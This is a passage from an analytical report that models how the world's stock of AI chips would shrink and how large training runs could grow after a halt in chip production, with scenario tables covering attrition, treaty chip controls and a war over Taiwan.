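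Epoch AI's figure of 20 million counts chips sold, without subtracting those that have since failed or been switched off. Epoch AI writes in its methodology that a chip's typical lifespan is probably three to six years, but uses this estimate only to justify leaving out sales before 2022.

The omission makes little difference while most of the chips are so new. If chips of all ages had been failing at 9% a year, the total would be about 7% too high.

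### Chips still on their way

Operators need time to install the chips they buy. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though by the end of the year it took only weeks. If the average delay across the industry was one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 and 4 million were not yet installed. If the delay was two quarters, about 12 million were running and 8 million were not yet installed.

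If factories had stopped at that moment, the running fleet would have kept growing for months as chips already made were installed. Installing another 4 million would have raised capacity by 25%, enough to offset two and a half years of attrition at 9% a year. Installing 8 million would have raised it by 67%, enough to offset more than five and a half years.

Factories would also have unfinished chips. If they could complete one more quarter's output at the pace of late 2025, they would add roughly 4 million H100-equivalents. Whether they could would depend on the cause of the cut-off. A war could trap unfinished chips in Taiwan. A treaty might let factories finish them, or it might forbid operators from installing even the chips they had already bought.

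### Four attrition scenarios

The projections below apply the formula S(t) = S₀·exp(−δt) to assumed loss rates and do not come from a published forecast. They show what would follow from each rate, but not which rate is right.

An annual failure rate of 4% is close to Titan's recorded rate over its whole life. The rate would be 9% if every GPU and HBM interruption in the Llama 3 log had killed a chip. The GATE model uses 30%. In the fourth scenario, chips fail at 4% a year until they are six years old and at 30% a year after that. Titan's old GPUs may have reached 30% in 2016 and 2017.

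| Scenario | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 96% | 89% | 82% | 67% | 17 |
| 9% a year | 91% | 76% | 64% | 41% | 7.7 |
| 30% a year | 74% | 41% | 22% | 5% | 2.3 |
| Wear-out from year six | 96% | 89% | 82% | 24% | 7.5 |

The second and fourth scenarios have almost the same half-life, but a government planning for them would face different problems. At a steady 9%, capacity declines noticeably from the start. With late wear-out, the fleet still has 82% of its capacity after five years and then loses most of it in the next five.

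The wear-out row assumes that every chip was new at the cut-off. In a fleet that triples every year, the average chip is about 11 months old and a few are much older. Allowing for age lowers the five-year figure from 82% to 77% and the ten-year figure from 24% to 19%.

All four rows also assume that technicians move working chips out of damaged nodes and that operators keep running old chips that still work.

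#### Years needed to undo one year of growth

Because the stock tripled in 2025, it must have been about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. A cut-off at the end of 2025 would have taken a long time to bring it back to that level:

| Scenario | Years to return to the end-2024 level |
|---|---|
| 4% a year | 27 |
| 9% a year | 12 |
| 30% a year | 3.7 |
| Wear-out from year six | 8.9 |

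Even a small fraction of the fleet would be large compared with what a single training run needs. At a loss rate of 30% a year, 20 million H100-equivalents would shrink to about 1 million after ten years. If the 100,000 chips in Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra were Blackwells, they would equal 250,000 H100s. The remaining chips could then support about four jobs of that size at once, provided someone could bring them together.

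### Lost chips and missing growth

A cut-off would also prevent the expected growth in capacity, and in the first few years this would matter far more than attrition. Suppose capacity is 100 on the day of the cut-off and would otherwise have grown 2.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for Nvidia chips. It would have reached 230 after a year. With no new chips and 9% attrition, it falls to 91 instead, or 40% of the expected level. Missing growth accounts for 130 (94%) of the 139 shortfall, and lost chips account for the other 9.

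| Years after cut-off | Expected capacity | Share left with no attrition | Share left at 9% | Share left at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 43% | 40% | 32% |
| 3 | 1,217 | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 | 6,436 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

With the more recent growth rate of 2.6-fold, the share left after one year at 9% attrition would be 35%.

The losses in the later rows are probably too large, because growth might have slowed even without a cut-off. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It argues that the leading companies could not keep up their recent growth for more than a few years unless AI transformed the economy. But even if capacity would otherwise have grown by only 30% in the first year, missing growth would account for 78% of the shortfall at 9% attrition.

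The lost growth would be larger for some work than these figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in the year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, because this work also depends on memory and on the links between chips. After a year without new chips, a fleet with 9% attrition would have only 20% of the agent capacity that another year of such growth would have produced.

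### How much larger one training run could be

A company could still train a larger model than before by using more of the existing chips. The upper limit is a run that uses all of them. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at its peak. Assume that a run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and achieves 30% of the peak. Then 20 million H100-equivalents could perform

20,000,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8,640,000 = 1.0 × 10²⁹ operations

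The largest training run in an overview of Epoch AI's findings is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The whole fleet could therefore support a run about 205 times as large. The same overview says that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, runs would reach the limit after

ln(205) / ln(5) = 3.3 years

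Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, four- to sixfold a year, gives 3.0 to 3.8 years. Halving or doubling the assumed utilisation changes the estimate by only about five months.

Attrition makes surprisingly little difference here. If the fleet shrinks at rate δ while training runs grow fivefold a year, they meet after

t = ln(205) / (ln(5) + δ)

At 9% attrition, the time until training runs would need the whole fleet falls from 3.3 years to 3.1. At 30%, the highest rate in the table, it falls to 2.8 years, only about six months sooner than with the original estimate. Training runs are growing so fast that they would need the whole fleet long before most of the chips failed.

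A later cut-off would give about the same answer, because training runs and the fleet have both grown. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Blackwells for five months, at the same 30% utilisation, the run took about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly four times as many as Grok 4. A fleet of 53 million H100-equivalents could support a 100-day run about 140 times as large, enough for 3.1 years of growth in training runs. OpenAI may have used more chips, which would shorten that time.

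### What one company could use

No company could use all the world's chips in one run, so the table repeats the calculation for smaller amounts of computing power. The figures for the five leading developers and for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates the computing power each was using at the end of 2025. The five are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

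| Computing power available for the run | H100-equivalents (millions) | Size compared with Grok 4 | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 | 205 times | 3.3 |
| The five leading developers together | 6.1 | 63 times | 2.6 |
| Everything Google owns | 5 | 51 times | 2.4 |
| Everything OpenAI uses | 1.7 | 18 times | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's research and training share | 0.87 | 9 times | 1.4 |
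| The largest single site | 0.7 | 7 times | 1.2 |
| Half of OpenAI's research and training share | 0.44 | 4.5 times | 0.9 |
| A fifth of OpenAI's research and training share | 0.17 | 1.8 times | 0.4 |

All of these times are slightly too long. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so on the fivefold trend, the largest run would have more than doubled by the end of that year. Correcting for this shortens the time in each row by about half a year and reduces the last one to zero.

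A company that kept dividing its computing power in the same way could not do larger training runs once its fleet stopped growing. To do so, it would have to take chips from other companies or from its other work, and each of these changes would help only once.

#### Divided ownership

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI says OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips through long contracts, so it would not immediately lose access to them if chip production stopped, but the owners could later charge far more or keep the chips for themselves.

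Renting also lets computing power move quickly to whoever values it most. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. After a cut-off, such deals would be the main way for a company to add capacity, and each would reduce another company's capacity. A government could also requisition chips or force companies to pool them.

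Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. In its scenario, their computing power quadruples every year while the world total triples, so their share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. If the world total stopped growing but the two companies' computing power kept quadrupling every year, they would need every chip in the world after 14 to 16 months.

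#### Scattered sites

The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's overview is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since overtaken it. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If no new chips could be made, continuing that trend would require moving chips from other sites.

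Moving the chips to one site would require a building with enough power and cooling. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing, 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 31 gigawatts. Companies would more likely try to link existing sites. This could raise the limit well above 700,000, although slower connections between distant sites would waste some of the extra capacity.

#### Inference and experiments

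In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between serving users and developing new models. Moving all the chips that served users to development would double the computing power available for it, but around a billion people would lose access to OpenAI's products, and the company would lose the income from them. A company with a state sponsor might be able to afford this. Others would have trouble paying for electricity, let alone for the scarce chips they rented.

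In 2024, most of OpenAI's development computing went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Even the row in the table that gives half of it to one run therefore assumes a larger share than OpenAI used that year. Developers could postpone experiments to make room for a larger run, but they use experiments to decide how to train the next model. Without them, a company would risk using its largest run ever on an untested design.

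#### Longer runs

Training for longer would also help. A 300-day run could use three times as many operations as a 100-day run on the same chips, which is equal to about eight months of fivefold annual growth. The longer run would delay the finished model, and improvements found during the run might come too late to include. Normally, a company would also fall behind competitors that waited for better chips, but this would not happen after a cut-off because no better chips would be made.

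Once a company had used up these options, its largest run would shrink in proportion to the fleet. At 9% annual attrition, a run of the same length using the same share of the chips would be half as large after 7.7 years.

### Better methods

Developers also find ways to get the same results from fewer operations. If A measures how much a given number of operations can achieve, a fleet with capacity S has an effective capacity of A × S.

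To keep effective capacity constant, A would have to grow by 9.4% a year at 9% attrition and by 35% a year at 30%. If researchers doubled A every year, effective capacity would rise by 83% a year at 9% attrition and by 48% a year at 30%. These illustrations are not forecasts, but they show that progress could continue on a shrinking fleet if research went well. Epoch AI similarly points out that, during a slowdown in normal times, companies can still study and train new models with a fixed amount of computing power.

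It is hard to predict whether A would keep growing as fast after a cut-off, because researchers test new methods by running experiments on the same chips. The number of chips available for those experiments would no longer grow every year, as it has in the past.

Falling prices are a poor measure of A. According to Epoch AI's overview, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. This covers running models, not training them, and some of the fall comes from cheaper and faster chips, which would no longer arrive.

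### The claim that chips last only a few years

Some supporters of an international AI treaty would control sales of chipmaking machines more strictly than sales of chips, partly because an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many years. They worry that a country could join the treaty, build up its industry and then leave.

An estimate of a few years may be right for how soon owners replace many of their chips today, but a treaty that restricted supply would slow retirement. As an estimate of how soon chips break, it fits only the 30% row of the scenario table, in which the fleet halves in 2.3 years. At a failure rate of 9% a year, 76% of the capacity is left after three years and 64% after five.

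Epoch AI's lifespan of three to six years also implies higher losses than the long-run average in any published count of dead accelerators. If chips failed at a constant rate and lasted three to six years on average, the fleet would lose 17% to 33% a year, and 19% to 43% of it would be left after five years.

The proposed policy is sound even if the claim about lifespans is wrong. Suppose that one country buys 1 million H100-equivalents and another buys machines that can make 1 million a year. The table shows what each has after ten years:

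| Attrition | Country that bought chips (millions) | Country that bought machines (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 0.67 | 8.2 | 12 |
| 9% a year | 0.41 | 6.6 | 16 |
| 30% a year | 0.05 | 3.2 | 64 |

The country with the machines is far ahead at every rate, so negotiators have good reason to control machines more strictly than chips. How loosely they can control chips depends on how long the chips last. If a member bought a million H100-equivalents and left the treaty the next day, it would probably still have most of that capacity five years later.

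The same applies to a ban that leaves existing chips in place. At 30% attrition, a fleet of 20 million H100-equivalents would take about 15 years to fall to 250,000, roughly the number Fithian's estimate implies for GPT-6 Astra. With wear-out from year six, it would take about 20 years. Inspectors might have less to do if the surviving chips were scattered in small numbers, but they couldn't assume that the fleet would become harmless within a few years. Better training methods would also let developers do more with the surviving chips.

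### How the fleet would fare after a war over Taiwan

People discussing a war over Taiwan tend to focus on how long other countries would need to replace its factories, and estimates range from about 10 to 15 years. They pay much less attention to how long existing AI chips would last, although the severity of the shortage would depend on both.

| Scenario | Capacity left after 10 years | Capacity left after 15 years |
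|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 67% | 55% |
| 9% a year | 41% | 26% |
| 30% a year | 5% | 1% |
| Wear-out from year six | 24% | 5% |

Experts on the chip industry have said that cloud computing would stop growing if Taiwan's factories closed. The table supports the same conclusion for AI in the first few years. Growth would end at once, but at 9% or less, existing services would keep most of their capacity for five years or more. Capacity over the following decade depends heavily on when chips wear out. These figures assume that operators could still get spare parts for the rest of the equipment.

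The effects would differ by country. If China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, it had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with about 14 million in the United States. At 9% attrition, China would lose roughly 180,000 of these in the first year. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, equivalent to 70,000 to 150,000 H100s, depending on the model. Other estimates are several times higher, possibly because the department counted only chips made entirely within China, which would be the relevant number in a war.

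If China could keep up that production and the United States had no source of new chips, China would have 1.3 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents after ten years and the United States would have 5.9 million. The American lead would shrink from about 7:1 to between 3:1 and 5:1. At 4% attrition it would shrink less, because the United States would keep more of its larger fleet. This comparison is rough because factories outside Taiwan might supply American companies with some chips, and Huawei might struggle to get enough high-bandwidth memory.
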